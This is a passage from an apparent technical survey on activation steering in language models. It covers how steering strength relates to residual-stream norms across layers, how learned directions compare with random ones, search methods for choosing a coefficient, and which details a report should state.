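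They did not test the explanation, for example by running layer 24 again with coefficients 2.5 times smaller. The norms are also hard to reconcile with other measurements. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports an average norm of 772 at layer 20 of the same model, and Dhor and Chen found that the norm grows by a factor of only 1.5 across the whole model. The position of layer 24 could explain the collapse on its own, since a vector added there passes through almost no further layers before the output.

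Gemma 2 9B had the opposite problem. Only 2 of 75 features failed to reach the threshold at layer 20, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36 of 42. The coefficients seemed too small for the late layer, as one would expect when a fixed coefficient is used on a residual stream with a larger norm. Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating the range of coefficients for each layer, which is sound advice whichever explanation is right.

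Kuli's study reduces relative strength with depth on purpose. It steers Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by adding emotion vectors at layers 0, 8 and 24 of 32. The length of the vector at layer l is

αₗ = 0.30 · (1 − l/31) · rₗ

where rₗ is the median norm at that layer. This gives η = 0.30 at layer 0, 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.07 at layer 24. In preliminary tests, spreading the addition over three layers worked better than concentrating it, and the overall strength worked best at 0.30. Above that, speech became unintelligible faster than the emotion improved. But Kuli reports no comparison with equal η at the three layers, so the taper is weak evidence that late layers need less.

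The same experiment gives stronger evidence about direction, because all the vectors had the same relative strength at each layer but their effects differed greatly. Kuli measured intelligibility by the word error rate, the rate at which a speech recognizer's transcript departs from the intended sentence. A classifier rated the emotion in each clip, and the table compares that rating with the classifier's rating of real recordings of the same emotion.

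| Added vector | Word error rate | Emotion score, relative to real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | |
| Four random directions | 21.3% to 28.7% | |
| Angry | 32.2% | 25% |
| Sad | 51.4% | 145% |
| Happy | 61.8% | 76% |
| Surprise | 71.5% | 30% |

The surprise vector did the most damage and mostly made the speech sound happy. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing.

Other studies found the same gap between learned and random directions. In Zhou's model, the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random direction of the same length had no significant effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared the sum of three feature directions with 50 random directions, at settings that changed the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount. The features produced placeholder text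 in 7 of 72 outputs, and the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400.

Learned directions also need different steering strengths at a single layer, where the residual stream norm is the same for all of them. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest effective coefficient ranged from 2 to 10 across features. Features with many similar neighbours in the autoencoder tended to need smaller coefficients, perhaps because steering one of them also pushes the model along related directions. The *Typhoon* study found that moving from calm prose to storm was easy, but moving back along the same axis was harder.

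Layers can differ in the same way. Sinii and colleagues found two weak layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Someone who swept η at one of them might conclude that the behaviour is hard to steer, when a vector one or two layers away would have worked.

### Choosing a strength

The best η depends on the model, the layer and the direction, so researchers still have to search for it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search. The first step finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration include a few tokens having nearly all the probability, or predictions that hardly depend on the prompt. The second step searches below that maximum for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping some measure of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a limit.

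Cross-entropy rises quadratically with η near zero, so one measurement gives a rough forecast of others and can shorten the second step. If η = 0.05 raises cross-entropy by 0.01, then η = 0.10 should raise it by about 0.04, and a limit of 0.05 on the increase would allow η ≈ 0.11. The forecast assumes a well-trained model and fails further from zero, so the researcher should also measure the increase at the chosen η.

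Another way to use a quality limit is to compare methods at that quality. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this with a binary search over coefficients from 0 to 10. The search measures coherence at the midpoint of the range, then continues in the upper half if coherence is above the target and in the lower half otherwise. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.01. The paper then estimates trait strength at exactly the target coherence by interpolating between the two nearest measurements. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises.

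*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calibrated steering strength to disturb the model but leave it able to resist. The threshold for each sparse-autoencoder feature was the strength at which the model's first attempts at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. These thresholds varied so much that the paper calibrated every feature separately. Single answers were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, so it estimated the thresholds with a bisection method designed for noisy measurements.

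Limiting the loss of accuracy on some benchmarks does not prevent losses on others. Raj accepted a coefficient only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on three benchmarks stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions. With the 1-point limit, 32 of 56 combinations got no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 kept both their effect and their accuracy. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 kept both, and with the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. Settings that met the 3-point limit still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the limit did not cover, by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

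A steering strength can pass common quality checks and still degrade the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports settings where the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, flagged no output, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A strength that passes a test on single replies can also fail in longer conversations. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method for each concept and then ran 20-turn conversations. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first turns to 13% in the last.

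Most of the cost of a search comes from trying every strength at every layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, reduce it by choosing the layer before steering. They project the training examples onto the steering vector and compute

d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (typical spread within a group)

where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. A high d′ means that examples with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. The calculation uses only the activations that produced the vector, so it requires no additional runs of the model.

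The experiments covered five behaviours in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97%. For free-form answers, the top three layers recovered 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the training activations, while the top layer alone recovered as little as 33%.

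The method shortens the search over layers but not over strength. At each selected layer, Hundia and colleagues still tried multipliers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on the raw vector. For free-form answers, they kept only the multipliers that gave more than 28 fluent replies out of 32. The length of v relative to the stream varies with the layer, so a multiplier of 3 can give a different relative strength at each one. A natural extension is to choose three layers by d′ and then sweep the same values of η at each, but they did not test this.

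A single value of α may not be enough, even after a careful search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict from theory that the most effective α depends on the text. *Control Reinforcement Learning* uses an adaptive coefficient, partly because residual stream norms grow with depth.

### What a report needs to state

To reproduce a steering strength, a reader needs the length of the added vector and the norm of the residual stream it was added to. If the coefficient multiplies a raw difference vector, the reader also needs that vector's length before scaling. Papers that add several directions at once should report the length of their sum. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the sum of three unit directions had length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 added a vector of length 955.

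A report should also state which statistic it uses for the norm, the text and tokens it was measured on, and whether they included the starting token. These choices matter because the mean and median can differ, as can the norms of prompt tokens and generated tokens. The spread of the norms should be included to show how far single tokens depart from the stated η. The report should also give the layer, the point within the block, the steered positions and, for steering at several layers, the strength at each. Comparing two directions at the same η also requires the average alignment between the stream and the vector before steering, because it changes how far the addition turns the stream.

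For example, a paper might report that its difference-of-means vector had norm 14 and was scaled to norm 20, then added after block 13 at every generated token. It might also report that the residual stream there had a median norm of 100 across generated tokens in unsteered text, with a standard deviation of 12. A reader could then calculate that η was 0.20 at a typical token and about 0.23 at a token with norm 88, and that the raw vector was multiplied by 1.43.
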